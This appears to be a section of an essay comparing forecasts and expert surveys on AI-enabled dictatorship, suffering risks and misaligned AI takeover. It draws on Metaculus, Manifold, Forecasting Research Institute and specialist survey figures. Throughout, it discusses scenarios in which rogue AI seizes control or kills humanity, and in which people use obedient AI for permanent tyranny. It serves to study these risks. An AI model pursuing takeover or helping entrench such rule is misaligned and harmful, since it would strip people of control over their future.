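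A simple calculation shows how such a reversal could happen. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the future has a value of 1, except for a 1 in 3,500 chance that the future has a value of −X. Ordinary expected value favours the future over extinction unless X is more than about 3,500. A rule that squares the probability of the good outcome and gives the remaining weight to the bad one roughly doubles the weight of the bad outcome, so the limit falls to about 1,750. If X is 2,500, the two rules give opposite answers.

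Critics reply that nobody knows how much risk future people would accept for themselves, and that even strong risk aversion would be a reason to make the future safer rather than to cut it short.

### Whether people would relieve more suffering than they cause

A future under human control could also reduce suffering that already exists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the net effect from the standpoint of someone who cares only about reducing bad things. They guess a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings that matter morally, in which case future people would use a quarter of their altruistic resources to help them. They also guess that people will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic goals as to goals directly opposed to them, such as cruelty.

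Under these assumptions, one part in 40, or 2.5%, of the relevant resources goes to cruelty, and 20% × 25% of nearly all the rest, or about 5%, goes to relieving existing suffering. If resources spent on relief and on cruelty are equally effective, future people would relieve about twice as much suffering as they deliberately create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the result an upper bound, because the universe may not contain that much suffering to relieve.

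DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio of altruistic to cruel spending should be at most 10 to 1, partly because well-meaning people may create suffering by spreading life. At 10 to 1, cruelty uses 10% and relief uses 4.5%, so future people would create more than twice as much suffering as they relieve. The amounts created and relieved are equal at 21 to 1, so the disagreement about whether humanity's survival reduces suffering is about whether the ratio is above or below 21, and nobody has data on that ratio.

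The ratio would probably be worse under a single ruler than in an open society. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if 5% of a society would like to hurt some group and 95% object, fewer than 5% will do it, because the majority passes laws against it. A majority can't restrain a dictator this way, because the dictator makes the laws. If 9% of such dictators used everything they had for cruelty and the others used everything for good, the ratio of good to cruelty would be about 10 to 1. This is a simplification, since most rulers would do neither, but it shows how concentrating power could worsen the ratio even if people's wishes stayed the same.

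### Arguments from sheer size

The scale of a possible outcome, even suffering by 10^25 beings, does not by itself make preventing it the top priority. Max Daniel made this point in *S-risks* (2017), a talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because s-risks are the worst risks and preventing the worst risks is best. Daniel objected that "worst" here refers only to how many beings a risk affects and how badly. It leaves out how easy the risk is to reduce, how many people are already working on it, and how likely it is, although the size of s-risks would not matter if their probability were zero.

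Daniel also denied that concern about s-risks is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should obey religious commands because hell, however unlikely, would be so bad. In Daniel's view, the wager rests on an arbitrary choice of one hell among many possible ones, whereas forecasts of s-risks draw on science and general knowledge about the world. Daniel thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

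That estimate gives little support to fears about cruel rulers, because Daniel thought that deliberate cruelty accounts for only a tiny part of the danger and that accidents and conflicts between agents account for most of it. His estimate covers s-risks in general, so it may be compatible with DiGiovanni's judgement that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction.

A more technical objection is that vast suffering is so specific an outcome that its probability is negligible. One way to set a probability before looking at any evidence is to start at 1 and halve it for every bit of information needed to describe the outcome. An outcome that takes 200 bits to describe then has a probability below 10^-60. Multiplied by Bostrom's 10^58 centuries, this gives less than one expected year of suffering, so even the largest published population estimate would not make the risk important.

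The answer is extremely sensitive to the length of the description, which nobody knows how to measure for a future society. If the description is 100 bits long instead of 200, the expected amount rises from less than a year to nearly 10^28 centuries. The objection is much weaker for human control than for an AI with arbitrary goals. A description of a cruel human mind may be very long, but such minds already exist, and so do prisons and torturers. A forecaster needs to add only that an AI obeys a cruel person whom nobody can remove from power. A starting probability should change with evidence, and history offers much evidence about cruel rulers, though none about rulers with astronomical resources.

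If 10^58 centuries of life could be miserable, they could also be happy. A classical utilitarian who multiplies the tiny chance of the miserable future by its size has to do the same for the happy one. The size then largely cancels out, and the conclusion depends mainly on how much likelier one future is than the other. For people who give suffering priority, the two sides do not cancel, so size affects their conclusions much more.

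An s-risk that is a tenth as likely as extinction but ten times as bad has the same expected disvalue. S-risks may therefore deserve attention even if they are only a tenth as likely as extinction, as skeptics sometimes say. That ratio should not be used to estimate the risk from cruel rulers, because it covers s-risks of every kind, including those caused by misaligned AI and by wars between AI systems. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the ratio implies a 1% chance of an s-risk, which is 35 times the illustrative 1 in 3,500 chance of permanent malevolent rule.

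## What forecasting platforms show

Most of the estimates so far come from individual researchers. Forecasting platforms pool the judgements of anyone who signs up, so their figures should depend less on one person's assumptions. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities, which the site combines. It awards users points for accuracy once the outcome is known. On Manifold, users trade shares with play money called mana. A share pays out if a particular event happens, so a share that costs a quarter of its payout implies a 25% chance.

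The public forecast closest to the subject of harmful human control covers five possible futures for AI. It doesn't estimate the chance of a worse-than-extinction outcome, and the two platforms' estimates differ by large factors.

### Five worlds

Two computer scientists, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, described these futures in *Five Worlds of AI* to make people's assumptions about AI explicit. They assigned no probabilities, but Metaculus users have done so since January 2024, in a question that closes at the end of 2049. The table shows the forecasts of 230 people in mid-2025, from Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024).

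| World | What happens | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls, or AI costs too much to use widely, and its effects disappoint as nuclear power's did | 11.8% |
| Futurama | AI changes life as much as the industrial revolution did, people use it as a tool, and on the whole it does a lot of good | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | The technology is similar, but the change is markedly for the worse | 24.7% |
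| Singularia | AI improves itself without human help and treats people as a benevolent god would | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse | AI is just as independent, but is hostile or indifferent to people, who die out | 16.5% |

In a later snapshot, from the second half of 2025, 245 Metaculus forecasters put AI-Dystopia at 26.3%, behind Futurama at 29.9% and ahead of Singularia at 18.3%. The other two worlds shared the remaining 25.5%. Earlier, with 220 forecasters, AI-Dystopia was at 22.9% and Paperclipalypse at 18.1%, so opinion has moved slightly towards harm by people and away from extinction.

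In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies watch people far more closely, mass job losses enrich a tiny elite, and existing inequalities become entrenched. AI also removes people's ability to refuse or subvert orders, which Aaronson and Barak call a central tool against oppression. Davidson's argument about coups depends on the same loss. Futurama and AI-Dystopia share their technical assumptions, so the mid-2025 forecasts imply that if AI brings a revolution but remains a tool, the harmful version is about 48% likely (24.7% out of a combined 51.8%).

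Some of that near-even split may be a matter of taste. Aaronson and Barak point out that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. People already disagree in this way about the present, when billions have escaped poverty but the world is still very unequal.

AI-Dystopia is also much milder than a worse-than-extinction outcome, because civilisation recognisably continues in it. Mass unemployment under a rich elite would count as AI-Dystopia, even if the harm were temporary. Martin's "Let Them Eat Cake" would probably count, even though its idle poor might face little repression.

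The worst human-controlled futures don't clearly belong to any of the five worlds. If a sadistic ruler used superintelligent AI to create trillions of victims, civilisation would not recognisably continue, but the AI would be neither a benevolent god nor the cause of human extinction. A society that relies on suffering digital workers might count as Futurama, because almost nobody in that world treats AI systems as sentient. The 27.1% for Futurama, the better of the two human-run worlds, could therefore include mass suffering.

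### The same worlds on Manifold

Manifold has two markets on the five worlds. Their prices at different times, which the next table shows, differ from those on Metaculus and from each other. The first market is Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and the second is Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*

| Market | Traders so far | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
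| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 73 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% |
| First | 77 | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% |
| Second | 44 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| Second | 51 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| Second | 55 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| Second | 69 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% |

In the second market, AI-Dystopia fell from 31% around September 2024 to 9% by January 2025, after only seven more people had traded. With another four traders, it was back up to 18%, while AI-Fizzle had fallen from 20% to 0.7%. A few bets in a small market can cause such swings, which no outside event explains. In the first market, one commenter bet 2,000 mana when trading up to then totaled about 9,900. The second market has since grown to 117 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a site that tracks markets.

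Traders in a busy market would correct a price that strayed too far, but here they have little incentive to do so because both markets resolve in 2150. Suppose the last prices in the table were available at the same time, with Singularia at 38% in one market and 19% in the other. A trader could buy Singularia for 19 mana in the cheaper market and bet against it for 62 in the other, then collect 100 whatever happened, as long as both markets resolved the same way. The 23% profit would come to less than 0.2% a year over 125 years. *How AI will save prediction markets* describes the same problem over much shorter periods, giving the example that skilled traders will ignore a year-long contract with an expected gain of 5% if American government bonds pay 6%.

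The markets' resolution rules further weaken the link between price and probability. Manifold's moderators will resolve the first market by giving their opinion in 2150, a date its description calls "too late for profit-seeking bets". The second market's creator will resolve it personally, using its price as a guide, and calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". Its traders are therefore betting partly on what other traders will think. One commenter on the first market asked why anyone would bet on an outcome, and another replied that the perceived probability might rise.

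Metaculus has more forecasters and an earlier date, so its figure of about 25% better reflects what people who follow the subject expect. However, the first market's description suggests that 2050 may be too early to tell which outcome has occurred.

### Questions about permanent rule

Questions directly about permanent dictatorship or vast suffering are rare on both platforms. The closest on Manifold is about the chance that by 2075 humanity will be extinct "or have suffered a fate worse than extinction" because of AI smarter than humans. It combines the two outcomes and doesn't separate AI that obeys people from AI that doesn't. Instead of making a simple yes-or-no ruling, its creator plans to ask philosophers, forecasters and other experts in 2100 what probability was right in 2023. Those experts would all be living in a world where humanity had survived, which might lead them to think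 the danger was small.

The Metaculus question *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* covers one route to permanent tyranny. In late 2024, 145 forecasters put the chance at 6%, with a range from 2% to 16.7%. Caplan thought that a world with a single country had a 25% chance of a totalitarian government lasting a thousand years. Multiplying the two gives 1.5%, or five times Clare's revised 0.3%. The 1.5% is probably too high, because a government of 80% of the world leaves room for free countries, and Caplan thought that their survival made lasting tyranny unlikely.

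Other Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance in late 2025 that advanced AI would lead to a singleton, a world with one dominant power. The question, *Will transformative AI result in a singleton?* (2023), had 59 forecasters. Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, quoted the resolution rule for such a question when the forecast was 45%. Under that rule, the answer is yes if more than half of the world's output can be attributed to the most powerful AI system within five years of the arrival of transformative AI. The forecast therefore doesn't distinguish between a system owned by a democracy, one owned by a dictator, and one that obeys nobody.

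Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions, most of which assume that AGI has not caused extinction. Two of them bear on how people would be governed and how they would live:

- In *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024), 36 forecasters gave a middle estimate of 13%. If this is the share of the world's people living in liberal democracies, it is almost exactly today's share, since about 1.05 billion of 8 billion people lived in one in 2023. The range runs from 8% to 25%.
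- In *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (2024), 47 forecasters gave a middle estimate of 5.18, with a range from 4.5 to 6.5. On the 0-to-10 scale of the World Happiness Report, that would be slightly below the typical country in 2020–2022, which was Bolivia at 5.68.

These forecasts describe a world similar to today's and suggest that few forecasters expect global tyranny to develop quickly. But both forecasts cover only the first five years, and a regime could take longer than that to entrench itself.

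Metaculus forecasts in the series are also inconsistent with each other. The forecast for will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) was 2% when 142 people had answered, and 1% with 168 people in 2026. Forecasters also gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Yet in the five-worlds question, forecasters gave Paperclipalypse a 16.5% chance by 2050, which is about eight times as high in about a third of the time.

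Different people answered the questions, but the format probably matters too. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* warns traders about the known bias of giving an outcome more total probability when it is split into several options and the alternative is left whole. Forecasters who see a list of five worlds may likewise start from 20% each and adjust too little. AI-Dystopia's 25% is close to that starting point, so a question about AI-Dystopia alone might well produce a lower number.

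In *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten lists the questions he would most like prediction markets to answer, including whether Trump will turn America into a dictatorship. He says these questions are hard for markets because some are long-range, some are conditional and some are difficult to resolve. A question about permanent AI-enabled dictatorship would have all three problems.

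### People who disagree about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked more precise questions of a much smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" that the institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community. The 11 "skeptics" were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

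The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One participant suggested a further survey on a wider range of outcomes, which produced estimates for human misuse of AI. Both groups thought "powerful AI" was about 90% likely by 2100, which in the survey means AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

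| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| People or AI cut the population to less than half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
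| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly through AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The fifth row is the forecast closest to lasting misery under human control. The researchers gave a global surveillance state as an example. Participants' answers had to cover outcomes that didn't overlap, so a future with low well-being counts only if at least half the population remains.

Skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group did to people deliberately using AI to harm well-being. This outcome accounts for more than half of the 7.6% total across the skeptics' six figures. Skeptics thought it 200 times as likely as AI deliberately killing everyone, while the concerned group thought it only a sixth as likely as that. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will rebel and still worry that people will use it to make life miserable.

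The risk looks greater as a share of the futures in which people deploy powerful AI and most of humanity survives. The skeptics' medians for all such futures, good and bad, add up to about 45%, so their 4% is roughly 9% of that total. The same calculation gives about 4% for the concerned group. Both shares are approximate because medians need not add up as one person's forecasts would.

A score below 4 is still far from a future worse than extinction. The researchers defined well-being as the average life evaluation in the median country, on the World Happiness Report's scale. Several countries already score below 4, and most people there would presumably not prefer that humanity had ended. The median also would not fall if a ruler tortured a minority, or if most of the suffering belonged to digital minds, who are not in the survey. And a regime could push the score below 4 for a decade and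 then collapse. The 2–4% is therefore an estimate of the chance of very unhappy societies, an unknown share of which would be worse than extinction.

This estimate is also much lower than the 25% for AI-Dystopia, although it covers fifty more years. Its threshold is stricter, and many of the societies that Metaculus users would call dystopian probably score between 4 and 8. The skeptics gave that range 25.5%, and the concerned group gave it 10%.

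Rosenberg and colleagues had to discard one skeptic's answers on well-being because the question contained a mistake, so the 4% is the median of at most ten people's answers. The researchers also chose participants for their disagreement about extinction, so neither group represents forecasters or AI specialists in general.

The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of the six outcomes in the table would happen within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of this before 2100, while the skeptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. (The skeptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because they are medians, which don't add.) The survey didn't break these longer-range figures down by outcome, so it doesn't show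 how much of the skeptics' 30% is for misery that people cause on purpose.

The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts about AI. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* was still looking forward to the panel's surveys on risk, so its first results did not update the 2023 figures on well-being.

### Checking the forecasts

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and after thousands of forecasts they can check whether it rains about 20% of the time when they say 20%. Forecasts of extreme AI outcomes don't get this feedback. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that people who bet on extinction in Manifold's markets can win only when they are dead, and people who bet against it can earn more elsewhere while they wait. A permanent dictatorship would leave people alive, but they might not be free to declare that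 it had arrived. One commenter on the second Manifold market joked that if AI-Dystopia comes true, someone will force the market to resolve as Singularia.

Vague criteria also make the forecasts harder to interpret. On the same market, one person asked whether "great harm" was closer to a super-addictive TikTok or to a near-extinction event, and another asked whether growing inequality would count. If forecasters have such different events in mind, the average of their answers isn't the probability of any one of them. Pfau guesses that fewer than 5% of questions on Polymarket, a real-money market, end in dispute, but thinks the AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus are much worse.

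Forecasters also copy one another. Metaculus shows the combined forecast next to the box where users enter their own, and a user with no strong view can repeat it. On a question that resolves in 2050, copying it carries little penalty for decades. The 245 forecasters on the five-worlds question may therefore have made far fewer than 245 independent judgements. Even in the institute's study, where people worked for weeks, one skeptic doubled a forecast of existential catastrophe because most other people's were higher.

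Other comments from that study show that some of the estimates had little reasoning behind them. One skeptic revised the number of zeros after the decimal point "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another multiplied their answers to a chain of separate questions and got about a hundredth of the estimate they had been giving directly. They had kept the direct estimate higher partly because the date was so far off and they disliked forecasting zero. People tend to give lower estimates when an event is split into many steps, and higher ones when it is split into many kinds of outcome. Any estimate for cruel or indifferent rulers that multiplies several factors is therefore prone to being too low.

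Even if the questions resolve clearly, one result can settle the disagreement only if the disaster happens. If there is no existential catastrophe by 2100, that result would favour the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1, since they gave it a 99.88% chance and the concerned group gave it 80%. On the well-being question, the skeptics gave a 96% chance that the disaster would not happen and the concerned group gave 98%, so a good outcome would favour the concerned group by only 1.02 to 1.

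### Whether policy should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their account, a good forecast needs either a record of past events or a tested theory. Insurers can estimate car accidents from millions of past cases, and astronomers can estimate asteroid strikes from physics and records of smaller impacts. Existential catastrophe from AI has neither, so forecasts of it rest on personal judgement, and a precise number makes that judgement look more solid than it is. They add that a track record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because the usual scoring systems barely penalise a forecaster whose probabilities for very rare events are ten times too high.

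The institute's study supports them in one respect. Two groups of careful people worked on the same question for eight weeks, and their final estimates differed by a factor of 167. A government that wanted to base a policy on the probability would have to decide which group to believe without help from the study.

For AI under human control, the objection applies more to some factors than to others. There have been hundreds of coups and many dictators, so a forecaster has some evidence about how often people seize power and what those people are like, even if AI changes both. No one has ever ruled permanently or been able to create trillions of victims, and Clare's 5% chance that an attempt at entrenchment succeeds is only an informed guess.

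In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that tracking the forecasts over time shows how people's beliefs about the risks, and about which policies would work, are changing. That is a good reason to keep asking the questions, though it doesn't make the answers accurate. The study also looked for questions that resolve by 2030 and would most change the groups' beliefs about the risk by 2100. The answers may show which group forecasts better in the short run, but the institute leaves open how far success by 2030 should make anyone trust a forecast for 2100. A commenter on its summary thought the evidence already deserved some weight, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records.

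A second reply is that governments can't avoid the question. A government that ignores a danger acts as though it were small, and that unstated estimate is no better founded than a stated one. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favoring policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their advice works well for measures that are cheap and useful in most futures, such as making it hard for one official to command an army's AI systems alone.

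The advice is harder to follow when protection against one danger increases another. Aaronson and Barak think that if the choice is between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, rules should spread AI development widely, through competition law and open science, so that no company or government gains too much power. If the danger is Paperclipalypse, they think only something as drastic as a worldwide halt enforced by armies would help. Such a halt would need a very powerful authority, which the first policy tries to prevent. A government choosing between these policies needs at least a rough idea of which danger is greater, even if it can't put a trustworthy number on either.

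## How likely human-caused and AI-caused catastrophes are side by side

Comparisons between the danger from rulers with obedient AI and the danger from AI itself are fairest when both figures come from the same person or group, because many of the shared assumptions cancel out. Clare put the chance of permanent totalitarian rule over roughly the next century at 0.3%, while the forecaster Peter Wildeford put the chance that an AI-enabled dictatorship will rule the world in 2100 at 4%. These estimates differ about thirteenfold even though the events are similar, so comparing one person's figure for dictators with another's for rogue AI would mostly reflect how differently the two people think about AI.

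### Wildeford's forecast for 2100

In 2023 Wildeford divided the possible states of the world at the end of 2100 into seven outcomes whose probabilities add up to 100%. The right-hand column of the table leaves out the futures without a transformation or disaster and rescales the remaining 27% to 100%.

| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Chance | Share of the 27% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadly like 2023, with no more change than between 1946 and 2023 | 73% | – |
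| A rogue AI rules the world | 9% | 33% |
| Life is good for humans, but society causes another moral disaster, such as mass abuse of digital minds | 6% | 22% |
| AI is aligned and the future is really great | 5% | 19% |
| A dictatorship that somebody set up by misusing AI rules the world | 4% | 15% |
| Everybody is dead for some other reason, such as nuclear war or a pandemic | 2% | 7% |
| A rogue AI has killed everybody | 1% | 4% |

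Rogue AI accounts for 10% in total, which makes it two and a half times as likely as the dictatorship, at 4%. Adding the moral disaster's 6% brings human control to the same 10%, since people are in charge in that future, as in the rich society that runs on digital workers. But Wildeford's examples of a moral disaster include widespread factory farming, and many people would not consider a future with factory farms worse than extinction.

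The 4% covers mild dictators as well as cruel ones. If 9% of them were malevolent, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of a malevolent world dictator would be about 0.4%, or 1 in 270. The chance that such a dictator would rule permanently is probably lower, because a dictatorship that exists in 2100 could still fall later.

Wildeford called these views very incomplete and in flux, and did not know how seriously anyone should take a forecast more than 75 years ahead. The 73% is probably the most outdated figure, because it reflects what Wildeford expected in 2023. The typical participant in a 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. If the 73% fell to 20% and the other outcomes kept their proportions, the probability of the dictatorship would rise to about 12% and that of rule by rogue AI to about 27%.

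The proportions might change. If powerful AI arrives sooner, developers have less time to align it, which makes rogue AI more likely, and legislators have less time to limit what a president or chief executive can do with it, which makes dictatorship more likely. The rescaled shares reflect how Wildeford compared the dangers in 2023 and are not a forecast for today.

Wildeford has since written about the first danger in a newsletter, The Power Law. In the subtitle of a September 2025 post on whether superintelligence would kill everybody, Wildeford wrote that anyone who isn't "at least a little doomy" isn't paying attention. That shows concern about AI itself, but not whether Wildeford would still put the chance of a dictatorship at 4%.

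### What Christiano's larger figure contains

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, also published estimates in 2023. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His breakdown doesn't support treating the difference of 24 percentage points as the risk from people who misuse AI.

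| Part of the 46% | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity damages its future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% |

People would cause most of the deaths in the third row, but that row covers mass death rather than lasting rule. Christiano gives three examples for the last row: people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, and making unwise commitments. Only the dystopia resembles permanent rule by a cruel or indifferent controller, and he does not say how much of the 15% it accounts for, so 15% is the upper limit of his estimate for that outcome. If the dystopia made up a third of the 15%, its chance would be 5%, close to Wildeford's 4%.

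The gap may also leave out some harm by human controllers. A society that prospers while its digital workers suffer has not obviously damaged humanity's own future, so someone using Christiano's categories might not count it in the 46%. The 22% for takeover is similarly hard to interpret, since Christiano thought a world governed by AI might not be objectively terrible. He gave an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover.

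Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate for takeover by AI systems that people build had much to do with his job, and he advised readers not to defer to him even on that.

In September 2026, the month he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). "Expect" implies a chance above 50%, but this doesn't prove that his overall estimate has risen, because the remark is conditional and his 22% estimate was not. Both could hold if, for example, he thought loss of control was 60% likely without better alignment and saw a 37% chance that developers would go ahead without it.

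### Specialists divide the blame

In an older, larger survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, and divide 100% probability among five scenarios and "other". In three of the scenarios, misaligned AI takes control of the future. The fourth was a war in which people deliberately used the weapons, but which would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI. The fifth was intentional misuse of AI outside such a war.

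The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. Averages, unlike medians, can be added across scenarios. The average was close to 15% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other", so war and misuse together received about 30% and misaligned AI about 45%.

Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also disagreed sharply, and for every scenario at least one person gave a share of 70% or more. The similar medians therefore don't mean that most respondents thought the scenarios equally likely. About three quarters of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less.

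The list had no option for permanent tyranny, so the survey is a poor guide to lasting human rule. A respondent who feared a dictator could have chosen either misuse or "other". Martin, who had access to the "other" responses, found that some described a world that is too stable and extremely bad, and added a category for totalitarianism to cover them. Nobody can recover how large a share those answers made up. Martin also reads the medians for war, misuse and "other" as about 40% of the total, but that figure includes infrastructure failures and a gradual erosion of values, which can happen without an ill-intentioned ruler.

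The definition of the catastrophe was also a problem, because it covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this could include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The researchers agreed that they should have clarified this, and Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

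Two years later, Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and a 38% chance of any existential catastrophe from AI. The 38% assumes that someone develops AGI by 2070 and the 25% doesn't, so the difference between them doesn't measure the risk from other causes. Future Matters, a newsletter, reported that takeover made up roughly four fifths of the group's overall AI risk. On that basis, takeover accounts for about 30 of the 38 points, and all other causes, including human misuse, account for about 8. The 11 forecasters' individual estimates for any existential catastrophe from AI ranged from 4% to 98%.

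An even older pair of estimates has the same order. Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at about 10% from unaligned AI and about 2% from "other anthropogenic risks", a category that includes nanotechnology. The 2% is not an estimate for AI under human control. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of Ord's figures and dozens of others, warns that such estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many estimators had probably seen each other's numbers. Several early sources that put misaligned AI first are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

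### What people who work on the risks wanted in 2026

The most recent survey of specialists in these risks took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field. Organisers published the answers of 59 attendees. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set ranged from 5% to 95%.

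The question didn't specify who would cause the disempowerment. 80,000 Hours describes AI-enabled power concentration as the political disempowerment of almost all humans, so an attendee who shares that view could count a dictatorship toward the 25%. An attendee who takes disempowerment to mean humanity as a whole losing control to machines would leave it out. The comments show that people read the question differently. One respondent would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

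The attendees rated how much effort the community should put into addressing each kind of takeover, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more effort on it. Misaligned takeover averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

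Respondents can want more effort on a danger without thinking it more likely. The question was about additional resources, so the answer depends on how many people already work on each problem and how much the next person could achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned takeover is 20% likely and 1,000 people work on it, while human takeover is 4% likely and 50 people work on it. Someone who divides each risk by the number of people working on it would send the next recruit to human takeover, where the risk per worker is four times as high. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that the answers mainly reflected neglect. Another chose "more" for human takeover partly because politicians and the public may find it easier to understand.

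80,000 Hours puts power-seeking AI at the top of its list of problems and power concentration among the most pressing. The list is meant to guide people's careers and takes account of more than probability, so a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a catastrophe is more likely.

Critics also doubted that the 59 people represent the field. One commenter said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, had put memos promoting work on human takeover on the reading list, and had then polled them. The commenter guessed that this cluster makes up about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Others noted that a gathering of AI safety leaders selects for people already worried about AI.

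An organiser accepted that the event selected for people concerned with existential risk, and that some attendees answered after reading the memos. But the organiser, who didn't have full data on the timing, thought many had probably answered before reading them, and said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent. The dispute matters more for the 43 out of 59 figure than for the 25% figure, because the memos could have directly influenced which topics seemed neglected.

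A smaller problem is that attendees may have interpreted the resource question differently. A commenter guessed that some asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget to divide among causes. A slightly negative score for misaligned takeover may only mean that some attendees thought it already had its fair share.

### Other views from 2026

Scott Alexander gives separate probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, but they don't distinguish human takeover from AI takeover. He defines a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, and gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to do so. If they don't, he gives an additional 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. If that 30% is a conditional probability, it applies to the remaining 80% and comes to 24% overall.

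The 24% combines three causes: AI that is only partly misaligned, AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, and a war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. If the three were equally likely, the chance of an abhorrent regime would be 8%, but Alexander doesn't say they are. He thinks a corporate coup would need an implausible conspiracy among executives, alignment staff and security staff. He finds a government coup scarier, but expects the American public to have many chances to prevent one. Davidson argues that AI removes the need for accomplices, which directly challenges Alexander's view of corporate coups.

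In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave an 18% chance that power centralization would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, and about a 17% chance that AI pursuing its own goals against human ones would. Assuming governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the experts lowered these estimates to 11% and 9%.

The 18% is a weak guide to the likelihood of permanent rule. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines power centralization as any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that spreads the benefits unfairly. Its severity scale treats "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, so an abusive monopoly that cost the public that much would qualify too. The experts rated only risks in their own areas of expertise, so the 18% and the 17% come from partly different groups.

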